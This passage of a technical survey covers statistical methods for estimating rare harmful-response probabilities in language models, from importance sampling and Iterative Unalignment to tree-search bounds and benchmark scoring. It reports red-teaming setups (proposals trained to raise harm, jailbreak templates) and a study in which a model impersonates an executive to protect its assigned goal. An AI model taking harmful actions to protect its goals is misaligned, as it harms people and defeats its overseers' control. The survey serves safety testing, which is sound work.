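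Importance sampling reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of samples, because each sample takes more computation. Yang and colleagues used trained versions of two small models as proposals and found that an importance sample took 10% to 14% more computation than a plain sample. Mixing adds more than that, because both the steered and the unsteered model have to run for every mixed token. If mixing doubles the computation needed for generation, a 10-fold to 20-fold saving in samples becomes a 5-fold to 10-fold saving in generation, before counting the trial responses. The judge still reads 10 to 20 times fewer responses, which matters when the judge is a large model or a person.

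Angell and colleagues also give formulas for models that write out their reasoning and for longer conversations, but did not test these formulas. The weight has to cover every reasoning token even if the judge reads only the final answer, because the answer depends on the reasoning. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and multiplying that many ratios can make the weights very uneven even when the models differ only slightly. Switching back to the target model after the first few tokens would limit this, if those tokens are enough to make harmful answers common.

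## Estimating rarer events and checking the estimates

### How an estimate can be far too low without any warning

Suppose that a prompt has a harm probability p of one in 10,000 and that the target model produces harmful responses by two routes. On the first, which accounts for 90% of p, it starts to refuse and then complies. On the second, which accounts for the other 10%, it complies from the first word. A tester builds a proposal model that takes the second route half the time and the first route only once in 100,000 responses. For simplicity, assume that all responses on the same route have the same importance weight.

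A sample of 1,000 responses from this proposal contains about 500 harmful ones. In 99% of samples, they all come from the second route, and each has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate is then 500 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in 100,000, which is a tenth of the true value. In the other 1% of samples, a response takes the first route. Its weight is 0.00009/0.00001 = 9, so the estimate is about 0.009, which is 90 times too high. The estimate is unbiased because its average over all samples is exactly p, but a tester who draws one sample will almost always get a tenth of p.

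The usual diagnostic for importance sampling is the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weights are spread:

effective sample size = (Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i²

The effective sample size equals n if n responses have equal weights, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. For the 500 harmful responses in the example, it is 500, the best possible value, in 99% of samples. It falls to about 1 only when the sample includes a response from the first route. A tester who discarded such samples as faulty would lose the only evidence of the missing 90%.

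Estimating the chi-square divergence from the sample fails in the same way. The estimate is zero in 99% of samples, while the true divergence is about 40,000. With that divergence, reaching a 10% relative standard error takes about eight million responses, eight times as many as plain sampling needs.

Liu and colleagues measured an error of this kind when estimating how often a tiny language model trained on children's stories wrote a toxic continuation. Two importance sampling methods, tuned for highly toxic stories, came within 8% of the reference value. They then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The true probability rose to about 2.9 in 10,000, but the two methods gave 1.1 and 1.2 in 10,000 because their proposals rarely produced the milder stories that now counted.

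A tester can check for a missed route by drawing plain samples from the target and calculating the weight of each harmful response. In the two-route example, nine out of ten harmful responses would have a weight of 9 instead of 0.00002, which would expose the problem. But plain samples rarely contain a harmful response when p is small, so the check is impractical in the cases where importance sampling is most useful.

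### Why long responses make this worse

The weight of a response is the product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches between the two models build up. Suppose that the logarithms of these ratios vary independently among harmful responses, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that a typical ratio is about 20% above or below its usual value. The logarithm of the whole weight then has a variance of 0.04 times the number of tokens, L. If it follows a bell curve, the chi-square divergence is

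χ² = e^(0.04 · L) − 1

The relative variance of the weights is 0.5 for 10 tokens, 6.4 for 50, about 170 for 128 and almost 500 million for 500. At 500 tokens, the median weight is about 22,000 times smaller than the mean. Almost all of the harm probability at that length comes from a few heavily weighted responses that a sample of ordinary size is unlikely to include, so the estimate will usually be far too low, even though no single token looks unusual.

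Only the response's tokens add ratios to the product. Yang and colleagues point out that a long prompt adds none, because the prompt is the same under both models.

### Training a proposal with Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues designed a method called Iterative Unalignment for events much rarer than one in 10,000. Its proposal is the target model with small trained changes to its weights. They use LoRA, a technique that trains compact add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. Each of 300 training steps draws 128 responses from the current proposal and adjusts the add-ons to increase the average of

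surrogate − λ · penalty

The surrogate is a number that rises as the event becomes more likely. Training needs a surrogate because the judge's yes-or-no labels give almost no guidance when nearly every label is "no". Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. The surrogate could reward anything that makes the delete command more likely, since the failure can't happen without that command. Only the judge's labels determine which responses count in the final estimate.

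A surrogate that also gives high scores to harmless responses only wastes samples. Failing to give high scores to some kind of harmful response is a more serious error, because the proposal may then almost never sample responses of that kind and the estimate will be too low.

The penalty keeps the proposal from piling its probability onto a few responses. At every position in a response, it compares the two models' probabilities for the next token:

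penalty = Σ Q(u) · log(Q(u)/P(u)), summed over every token u in the vocabulary and then over the positions

This is the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Its largest terms come from text that the proposal produces too often, which appears in the training samples. The largest terms of the chi-square divergence come from text that the proposal produces too rarely, so a sample tends to miss them. In the two-route example, the average penalty for the whole response is about 5.1. The average is about 3.9 for a proposal that fails just as often but uses the routes in the target's proportions, so training favours the better proposal.

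The multiplier λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too large, the proposal stays close to the target and rarely produces the event. If it is too small, the proposal collapses onto a few phrasings. After each step, the program raises λ if the effective sample size, as a share of the batch, is below a threshold, and lowers it if above. The threshold is 0.5% of the whole batch until a tenth of the responses show the event. After that, the program counts only the responses that show the event and uses a threshold of 10%, which corresponds to a chi-square divergence of 9.

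Effective sample size therefore helps to guide the training, although it can't detect a route that the proposal misses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the measure coarse feedback. After training, they freeze the proposal, draw new responses from it and compute the ordinary importance sampling estimate.

### Reference probabilities down to one in a billion

Testing such a method requires events whose probabilities are already known. Counting occurrences takes far too many responses when the probability is one in a billion, so Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could measure without waiting for the events to happen. In the main group of events, a particular token, such as "ThumbnailImage", appears anywhere in the model's continuation of "Once upon a time".

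For an ordinary response, the program adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the chosen token at each position, stopping once the token has appeared:

p = average over responses of Σ P(chosen token | text so far), summed over positions before which the token has not appeared

The formula works because a token can first appear at only one position, so the probabilities for the separate positions can be added. If the model gives the token a probability of one in 10 billion at each of ten positions, that response contributes one in a billion to the average, even though the token never appeared in it. A single set of responses gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

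Yang and colleagues used about a million responses to estimate the probability that "ThumbnailImage" appears within 50 tokens. Their estimate was 4.0 in a billion, with a relative standard error of 0.74%. Plain counting would need about 4.6 trillion responses for the same precision.

These reference estimates can still be too low. Suppose an odd phrase occurs once in a billion responses and the token almost always follows it. The phrase would add about one in a billion to the true probability, but a sample of a million responses would almost never contain it. The standard error is calculated from the same responses, so it wouldn't reflect the missing probability.

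### Results for more than 300 events

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Of these events, 246 involved a single token, and 10 required three tokens, either in a fixed order or in any order. The other 63 occurred when a simple word-counting classifier scored the text's profanity above some threshold.

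They measured how many responses each method needs for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. In 50-token responses, for GPT-2 tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 responses and plain sampling about 92 million. Including training time, that is 37 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 24 days. For tokens in this range, Iterative Unalignment reduced computation by an average factor of more than 800 at every response length and accuracy requirement shown.

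A factor of ten is a loose standard, because a proposal could meet it while always missing a route that carries 85% of the probability. Even under the strictest requirement shown, a factor of about three, a proposal could miss a route carrying 65%. But in a closer look at five tokens, with probabilities from 6 in 10,000 down to 1.4 in 100 million, every estimate was within 36% of its reference, so those cases show no sign of a large missing route.

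The method is not worth using for common events. For responses of ten tokens, training takes as long as drawing about 46,000 plain samples from GPT-2. For the easiest three-token event, which happens about once in 400 responses, the method used 59 times as much computation as plain sampling.

| Event (GPT-2, 10-token responses) | Probability | Saving in samples | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
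| "the", "was", "people", in order | 1 in 9,700 | 113 times | 0.4 times (a loss) |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 196 times | 11 times |

The savings were smaller when the tokens could come in any order, because the proposal then has to cover all six orders. They were also generally smaller for Gemma-2 than for GPT-2. Yang and colleagues suggest that the weights may be harder to control in larger models and for more complex events.

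### How far these events stand in for harm

Experiments with single tokens test whether a method can raise a tiny probability a millionfold and still weight the responses correctly. This task is easier than estimating harm for two reasons. First, the surrogate is almost ideal because the program can read the chosen token's probability directly at every position, whereas nobody has a comparable signal for whether a response will help with fraud. Second, the responses are at most 50 tokens long, while harmful instructions can run to hundreds.

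The reference method may also favour easy events. A million ordinary responses can measure a token's probability to within 1% only if that probability is spread over many ordinary texts. Such an event depends little on unusual text that a proposal distribution could miss. Harm that occurs only after one unusual opening would be a harder test, but its reference probability would also be much harder to obtain.

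In a small test, Yang and colleagues took a proposal trained to produce the token "connect" and used it for events that also required other tokens or accepted alternatives to it. The error grew as the event became less similar to the surrogate. Some mismatch is unavoidable for harm, so the savings on single tokens are better read as an upper limit. Yang and colleagues say testing on realistic failures remains difficult because no one has reliable reference probabilities for them. They kept to small models and short responses because each method had to produce repeated estimates for hundreds of events.

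### Splitting a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It needs a score s that rises as a sample gets closer to the event, and a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the last of which marks the event itself. Then

p = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

A probability of one in 10,000 becomes four steps, each with a probability of one in ten. With 1,000 independent samples at each step, the relative standard error is about 19%. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 samples to reach the same error.

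Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use an adaptive version, which chooses the levels as it runs, to estimate how often a random input makes a network break a rule. One such rule is that a small change to an image should not alter the network's answer. At each stage, the program keeps the highest-scoring share of the samples, copies them to restore the original number, and changes each copy at random without letting its score fall below the current level. If no input breaks the rule, the levels could rise forever, so the program stops once its running estimate falls below a preset minimum.

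Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to the internal activations of small language models to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Like Wu and Hilton, they draw prompts at random and decode the output greedily, so their estimates are not the probability that a fixed prompt draws a harmful response.

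They also found that the best method depends on how the tester scores errors. Splitting did better than the strongest earlier method on two of three models when the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally. The earlier method, which tends to overestimate, could do better when the score gave much more weight to underestimates. A safety tester may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates.

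Finding a useful score for a language model's responses is difficult. If a judge gives every refusal a zero, there are no intermediate levels between refusal and harm. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also multiplies conditional probabilities over increasingly severe events, so it depends on a graded measure of severity.

### Copying promising partial responses

Sequential Monte Carlo applies a similar idea while the model is still generating the responses. The program extends many partial responses in parallel, copies the promising ones, drops others and adjusts the weights to correct for these choices. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues train "twist functions" to score how promising each partial response is.

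The ideal twist function gives the probability that a partial response will end in harm. In the toy model from the first section, it is 0.01 after "Sorry", 0.25 after "Well" and 0.90 after "Sure". Before the first token it is 0.047, which is p, so finding the exact function is at least as hard as estimating p. Training an approximate one on a yes-or-no event requires examples of the event, and Yang and colleagues object that these are hard to get when the event is rare.

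Zhao and colleagues also derive upper and lower bounds on the logarithm of a normalising constant. When the target is a yes-or-no event, this constant equals p. A wide gap between the bounds can reveal a poor sampler. The upper bound needs an exact sample from the target distribution, which here means a harmful response from the target model, so it is hard to use when such responses are too rare for plain sampling to find.

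Liu and colleagues' method, weighted ensemble, requires no training. At regular checkpoints, it groups similar partial responses and gives each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial responses open with a refusal and 10 with compliance. The program generates 500 continuations from each group, splitting the refusal group's total weight of 0.99 equally among its continuations and the compliance group's 0.01 equally among its own. Because each group keeps its total weight, the final estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, though poor groups make it noisier.

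Liu and colleagues compared this method with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the steering method of Angell and colleagues by estimating the probability of a toxic story, which was about one in 80,000. Over 40 runs of 14,336 responses each, the average estimate differed from the reference value by 4% for one version of weighted ensemble, 10% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 35% for steering.

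These differences are too small to rank the methods. The individual estimates varied so much that even an average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 26% of p for weighted ensemble and 47% for steering, and the reference rests on only 13 toxic stories. The spread of the estimates is more informative, and by that measure the best version of weighted ensemble needed about half as many responses as plain sampling, while the other two methods needed more. Liu and colleagues ran their competitors' methods themselves, so better tuning of those methods might have changed the result.

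### Markov chains of edited responses

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start with a complete response and edit it repeatedly. Each step cuts the response at a random position and has the model write a new ending. If the new response has a higher score, the program keeps it. If the score is lower by d, the program keeps it with probability e^(−b·d) and otherwise returns to the old one. A larger bias b makes the chain of responses favour high scores more strongly. The program runs chains at several values of b and combines the results with some plain samples to estimate probabilities under the unaltered model.

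This procedure needs only the model's text, not its weights or token probabilities. Outside testers could use it wherever a company lets them supply a partial response for the model to continue.

Dorman and colleagues tested it on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and asked how often its 100-token continuations were very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens, the chains reached scores that the same amount of plain sampling never produced. Many of the least readable stories were long repetitions of a syllable, such as "Trurururu", which the model gave a surprisingly high probability. A tester who designed a proposal around complicated vocabulary would probably have missed these repetitions.

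Successive responses in a chain resemble each other, so a chain can stay near one kind of response for a long time. Dorman and colleagues compared separate chains and discarded those that disagreed too much. They also doubled the length of the chains to see how much the estimates changed. Some of the estimates for the rarest scores changed by nearly 100%, so they treat those as correct only to the order of magnitude. They had no independent reference probabilities for the rarest scores.

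Yang and colleagues ran such a test by applying the Markov chain method to five of their token events, with 1.38 times the compute of Iterative Unalignment. The method estimated a probability of 6.2 in 10,000 to within 3%. For a token with a probability of about one in 87,000, its estimate was 35% too low, as was Iterative Unalignment's. For the three rarer tokens, the chains never produced the event, so the estimate was zero.

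Yang and colleagues, who ran this comparison, have a competing method. They used the same ten values of b for every token, with a maximum of 1, and did not tune for individual events. They might have found the rarer tokens with a stronger bias. They also tried a form of sequential Monte Carlo on ten tokens and found it slightly less efficient than plain sampling, but they replaced the learned twist functions with a short look-ahead, so the result is only weak evidence about the method of Zhao and colleagues.

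| Method | Rarest probability tested against a reference | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Activation steering (Angell and colleagues) | 1 in 10,000 | Harmful responses |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | About 1 in a billion | One token in a short response |
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | About 1 in a billion | Next token after a random prompt |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | 1 in 80,000; 1 in 400 for harmful requests | Toxic stories; harmful responses |
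| Markov chains (Dorman and colleagues) | 1 in 87,000, with zero estimates for rarer events | One token, in the test by Yang and colleagues |

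## Bounds computed from the model's token probabilities

Plain sampling uses only the judge's label for each response, but the program that runs the model also computes the probability of every token it draws. Multiplying these token probabilities gives the probability of the whole response. The harm probability p is the sum of the probabilities of all possible harmful responses, so the sum for the different harmful responses found so far is a lower bound on p.

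Suppose a tester of the toy model from the first section has found the harmful responses "Well, first" and "Sure, first". Their probabilities are 0.020 and 0.018, so p is at least 0.038. Finding either again does not raise the bound. The bound needs no confidence level, because it holds however the tester found the responses.

Harmless responses give an upper bound in the same way. The greedy response, "Sorry, no", has a probability of 0.891, so p is at most 0.109. Plain sampling would need 26 harmless responses in a row to give the same upper bound, and then only with 95% confidence.

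### Searching the tree of responses

Nazeri and colleagues treat the possible responses as a tree in which every branch adds one token and every path to the end is a complete response. The tree is far too large to search in full, so their program mainly searches the parts where harm seems likely.

It first needs a signal of approaching harm. An unrestricted model writes 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt. The difference between the target model's average internal activations on the two sets gives a "harmful direction". The program then repeats three steps:

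1. It picks the partial response with the highest score. The score is higher for partial responses that are more probable and whose activations point more strongly in the harmful direction.
2. It computes the probabilities for the next token and adds the K most likely tokens as new branches, with K set to 10 or 20.
3. The judge labels each new partial response. If the label is "harmful", the program adds that partial response's probability to the lower bound and stops exploring the branch.

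Half of the computing budget goes on this search. The other half extends promising branches with the most likely token at each step, until the text becomes harmful or reaches the length limit. (As printed, this second phase never removes a finished branch, so code that followed it literally could count the same response twice.)

Stopping at a harmful beginning saves a lot of computation. The probability of that beginning equals the total probability of all the responses that start with it, so the program can count them without generating them. A badly chosen harmful direction wastes computation but can't make the bound wrong.

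### How informative the lower bounds are

Nazeri and colleagues ran seven experiments on Phi-4 and two small Llama models, with requests about explosives, bank robbery and Wi-Fi hacking. Each method could generate up to 1,000 tokens. In most settings plain sampling found no harmful response, so its lower limit was zero, and the Clopper-Pearson upper limit was between 4% and 28%. The tree search usually found a positive lower bound in these settings, from about one in 10^39 to 1.3 in a million.

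Plain sampling had little chance, since those upper limits correspond to only 11 to 95 responses. The budget also leaves out some of the search's computation. Scoring a branch requires running the model, but the printed algorithm counts one token for a step that scores 10 or 20 branches.

Most of the bounds give very little information about p. Without cut-offs, p is above zero at any temperature above zero, so a lower bound of one in 10^39 adds almost nothing. Even with the highest bound, p could be anywhere between 1.3 in a million and 10%.

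The bound can be far below p. When Llama 3.1 8B answered a request about Wi-Fi hacking at temperature 1.0 with K = 20, 10% of the sampled responses counted as harmful, and the Clopper-Pearson lower limit was 2.7%. The tree search gave a bound of about 6 in 10^16, almost 50 trillion times lower than the Clopper-Pearson limit.

The bound is so low because the harm probability is spread over an enormous number of different responses. If each token of a 128-token response has a probability of 0.8, the response has a probability of about 4 in 10^13. Reaching a total of 1% would take about 25 billion such responses. Sampling doesn't have this problem, because it only needs to draw any one of the harmful responses.

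The search is better at finding unusual routes to harmful responses. For example, it found the odd fragment "IAA", which was consistently among Phi-4's ten most likely tokens despite its low probability, and after which the model complied. Plain sampling would be very unlikely to turn up this opening.

### When the lower bound can be wrong

The method assumes that a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows. A judge that searches for keywords satisfies this assumption because later text can't remove a word, but a judge that assesses meaning may not. If the toy model's judge labelled "Sure" harmful on its own, the program would count the branch's full probability of 0.020, even though a tenth of that probability leads to a refusal. Adding the other two harmful responses would give a "lower bound" of 0.049, above the true value of 0.047. Judging only complete responses avoids this error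 but takes more computation.

The bound holds with certainty only for the judge's labels, and in six of the seven experiments the judge was a keyword list. The list for bank robbery included "gun" and "fire", so a refusal that warned about gun violence would count as harmful.

The bound also applies only to decoding with the top-K cut-off, because the algorithm uses the probabilities computed after the cut-off. Removing the unlikely tokens makes the remaining ones more probable. If the ten most likely tokens hold 95% of the probability at each step, a 100-token response is about 170 times as likely with the cut-off as without it. The published figures could therefore exceed the model's harm probability without the cut-off. Multiplying the original probabilities along the same branches would give a smaller bound that is valid without the cut-off.

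### Bounds from both sides

A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe, as *BEAVER* points out. The program in that paper also counts the harmless responses it finds, which gives an upper bound. It always continues with the most probable unresolved branch, and stops when every remaining branch has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, it would need four runs of the toy model:

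| Model runs | Text extended | Confirmed harmful | Confirmed harmless | Bounds on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" | 0 | 0.891 | 0 to 0.109 |
| 3 | "Well" | 0.020 | 0.951 | 0.020 to 0.049 |
| 4 | "Sure" | 0.038 | 0.951 | 0.038 to 0.049 |

The paper proves that no other order of search reaches a given tolerance with fewer model runs. Its experiments cover five open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and three kinds of failure: leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. Each kind was tested on 300 prompts, with system prompts designed to cause failures and responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt counted as risky if the bounds put p above 10%, safe if they put it at or below 10%, and undecided otherwise. On the toxicity task, Llama 3.3 70B had 279 risky prompts, 1 safe and 20 undecided, while Qwen3 4B had 54 risky, 142 safe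 and 104 undecided.

On that task the program identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. But the sampling method also had to reach certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the different responses it drew. Sampling would do much better if the tester accepted a confidence interval instead. The budget of 2,500 model runs allows at least 78 responses, and 14 harmful ones among 78 are enough to put the Clopper-Pearson lower limit above 10%. Gemma 3 12B had an average harm probability of at least 68% on this task, so ordinary sampling would probably have classified most of its prompts.

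The paper also compares the program with a new implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method on 50 prompts per task. For toxicity, the program found 47 risky prompts for Gemma and 8 for Qwen3 4B, while their method found 20 and 6.

Low upper bounds are much harder to get. On the code task with Qwen3 4B, tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.1% and then to 0.01% raised the number of model runs per prompt from about 220 to 1,160 and then 6,130. The average gap between the bounds shrank only from 39 percentage points to 25 and then 15. If this trend continued, a gap of 0.1 points would take tens of millions of times as many runs. With plain sampling, about 3,000 responses that are all harmless are enough to show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%. At 32 tokens per response, that takes under 100,000 runs.

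Refusals cause much of the difficulty because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a small probability. In one test, 301 chains of reasoning by Qwen3 30B Thinking ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, but the program could prove the answer safe after only one of them.

More predictable decoding makes the bounds tighter. With a temperature of 0.7, top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20, the average gap on the code task fell to 1.1 points, at about 305 model runs per prompt. A developer who always serves a model under such settings can therefore get useful bounds with modest computation, at least for short responses. The bounds still depend on the computed probabilities being repeatable. Two runs with identical settings classified between three and six of the 300 prompts differently because the served probabilities varied slightly.

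### When the harm is one particular text

The lower bound can be close to p if only a few similar responses count as harmful. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model continues a passage from its training data almost word for word. It uses beam search, which here keeps the 20 most probable partial responses at every step.

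Llama 2 7B had about a 1% chance of producing a near-copy of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The lower bound on this probability was 89% of an estimate from 10,000 samples, and it took about as much computation as generating 20 samples. Twenty plain samples would have had an 82% chance of containing no near-copy.

The method works because a model that has memorised a passage concentrates its probability on a few versions of it. For another Gatsby passage and an older Llama model, just three continuations had a total probability of 0.36. The method should also suit tests for a leaked password or private record, but it suits a request for help with fraud much less well, because the model could word its help in very many ways.

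### Harmful reachability

Kapoor and colleagues use the term harmful reachability for p at a fixed response length. They estimate it with a bounded tree based on one from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025). At each step the program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to α, up to a maximum of k tokens. The judge labels the finished branches, and the program adds up the original probabilities of the harmful ones.

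If the limit of k tokens per step never takes effect, a tree of depth L keeps at least α^L of the total probability. Kapoor and colleagues give their settings as α = 0.99, k = 2 and L = 8, so this minimum would be 92%. But a limit of two tokens will often take effect. If the two most likely tokens hold 90% of the probability on average, the tree keeps about 43% after eight steps.

The length is a bigger problem, because the judge receives at most eight tokens of each response. That is enough to show that a model has started to comply but rarely enough to contain usable instructions. The result is not a lower bound on the harm probability of full responses, because a compliant opening can lead to harmless text. It can also miss harmful responses, since one that begins with a warning and then helps would count as harmless. The hundredfold difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in the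 first section therefore mainly reflects how likely each model is to begin complying.

The estimate still correlates with how often full responses are harmful. Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 harmful requests with 18 jailbreak templates, drew 100 responses to each combination, and had a different judge label them. The rank correlation between reachability and the observed share of harmful responses was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model. Reachability is therefore a reasonable way to choose which prompts to sample more heavily, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether the probabilities themselves are right.

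### Reading one answer token instead of sampling

A tester can also ask the model to choose between a harmful and a harmless option, labelled A and B, and read the probabilities of the two answer tokens. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested how well this forced choice predicts what a model does next. They gave Qwen2.5 32B a set of 252 dilemmas in which it could protect a goal only by causing harm, such as impersonating an executive to keep a hospital open. After the model answered A or B, they told it to act by calling one of two tools.

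Let w be the probability of choosing harm, q₁ the probability of a harmful action after that choice, and q₀ the probability of a harmful action after choosing to refuse. Then

p = w · q₁ + (1 − w) · q₀

Jaipersaud and Creager estimated q₁ as 0.981 and q₀ as 0.034, so p is about 0.034 + 0.947w. This line closely matched the rate of harmful actions over 30 samples per dilemma. However, w was near 0 or 1 in 197 of the 252 dilemmas, so there is less evidence about the values in between. The model could also see its own answer when it acted, which probably made its actions agree with its answers more often.

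The relationship does not hold for rare harm. If w is one in a million, the formula still gives a harm probability of about 3.4%, because the model sometimes acts harmfully after choosing to refuse. A tester who relied on w alone would underestimate that probability by a factor of about 34,000.

How often the model chooses harm also depends on the form of the response. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the dilemmas into fictional scenarios. The average probability of choosing harm was 37.5% in the forced choice, but the model chose harm in 47.8% of one-sentence answers and 73.8% of tool calls. When it had to discover the facts by reading a simulated mailbox, the rate fell to 2.8%, mostly because 84% of the runs ended with neither a harmful action nor a refusal.

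The token probability can replace sampling when the choice is the whole action, as when an agent outputs only "approve" or "reject". Otherwise it can do so only if q₁ is close to 1 and q₀ is much smaller than w, and a tester can check these conditions only by sampling what follows each choice.

Inserting an unlikely token reduces the number of samples needed for part of that check. In the toy model, a tester could start the response with "Sure" and draw 20 continuations, of which about 18 would be harmful. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit for 18 in 20 is 0.68. Multiplying it by the known 0.02 probability of "Sure" gives a lower limit of about 0.014 on p. With 20 plain samples, there would be a 38% chance that none were harmful.

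## Combining per-prompt estimates into a benchmark score

A safety benchmark contains tens or hundreds of prompts, each with its own harm probability. Testers usually want one score for the whole list. They can compute it in several ways, and two models can rank differently depending on the method.

### Four summaries of the same list

For a list of m prompts with harm probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_m, four summaries are useful:

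- the average harm probability, (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_m)/m
- the at-least-once rate for N attempts, which is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N over the prompts
- the share of prompts with a harm probability above some threshold
- the harm probability of the worst prompt

The table shows them for three lists of 100 prompts.

| List | Average | At-least-once rate, N = 100 | Share above 5% | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
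| All 100 prompts at 1% | 1% | 63% | 0% | 1% |
| Ten prompts at 10%, the rest at zero | 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One prompt at 100%, the rest at zero | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% |

If users send every prompt equally often, all three lists produce ten harmful responses per 1,000 requests, which is what the average measures. An attacker who can try each prompt 100 times will get a harmful response to about 63 prompts on the first list and to only one on the third. A developer deciding how many prompts need more safety training would look at the share of prompts whose probability is above a threshold. The worst prompt's probability matters most when a single harmful response would do great damage.

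Comparing two models' scores makes sense only if both scores summarize the per-prompt estimates in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing different summaries to a drug trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives real examples of differences between prompts that an average can hide. On MT-Bench, a test that compares two models' answers, GPT-4o mini won about half the time against GPT-4.1 nano. But GPT-4o mini had more than a 75% chance of winning on 23 of the 80 prompts, and GPT-4.1 nano had the same advantage on about 20 others. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, GPT-4o mini refused most prompts more than 95% of the time, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one prompt less than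 2% of the time.

They also argue that a single greedy run overstates reliability. On 27 web-research questions, one run gave 17 correct answers, while repeated runs suggested that only about six questions had a success rate above 90%. Most of that gap arises because a single run estimates the average success rate, not the number of questions above 90%. The single run's estimate was 63%, and the average over repeated runs was 54%.

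### Two sources of error in the average

Suppose that a tester draws m prompts at random from a large population and samples n responses to each. The observed share of harmful responses to prompt i equals p_i plus a sampling error. This error is zero on average and has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i)/n. The value of p_i also varies from prompt to prompt. Because the sampling error averages zero whatever p_i is, the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaging over m independent prompts divides the total by m:

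variance of the estimated average = B/m + W/(mn)

Here B is the between-prompt variance, the variance of the harm probabilities across the population. W is the within-prompt variance, the mean of p(1 − p). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses this formula to work out how many times to repeat each question in a benchmark.

When every label is yes or no, B + W equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average harm probability. The three lists above all have μ = 0.01, so for populations with the same mixes the total is 0.0099. If every prompt has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response, the total is all W. If one prompt in 100 always draws a harmful response and the rest never do, the total is all B. If a tenth of the prompts have a 10% chance and the rest have none, B is 0.0009 and W is 0.009.

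Extra samples per prompt reduce only the part of the error that comes from W. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so W is twice as large as B. Drawing two samples per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, drawing four cuts it by half, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds. Repeats help more when harm is uncommon and spread over many prompts. If a tenth of the prompts each have a 10% chance of drawing a harmful response and the rest have none, ten samples per prompt cut the variance by 82%.

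Lowering the temperature also reduces W, but Miller advises against it because it changes the probabilities being estimated. At the extreme, greedy decoding can give a precise score that is far too low.

### When differences between prompts count as error

The term B/m matters only if the prompts represent a wider population. A developer may only want to know whether a new version of a model does better than the old one on the same 313 prompts. Repeating that test would use the same prompts, so only the sampling error varies and the variance is W/(mn), with W calculated for those 313 prompts. A claim about how the model handles requests for help with fraud in general must also account for the other prompts the benchmark's creators could have chosen.

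*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Their work for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the same distinction applies to harm. According to NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of the work, the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the scores divided by √m) is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

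For a fixed benchmark, the tester can estimate the standard error of the average as

√(Σ p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)/(m²(n − 1)))

where p̂_i is the observed share for prompt i. This needs at least two samples per prompt, because with one sample every p̂_i is 0 or 1 and the formula breaks down.

The B/m term also assumes that the prompts are drawn at random from a population, which Miller describes as hypothetical and unseen. Benchmark creators don't choose prompts at random, and no standard error can correct for a list that leaves out some kind of request.

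### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, of which 100 have a harm probability of 10% and the rest have a harm probability of zero, and the wider population of prompts has the same mix. The average harm probability is then 1%. The tester can collect at most 10,000 responses. The table gives the standard error of the estimated average in percentage points.

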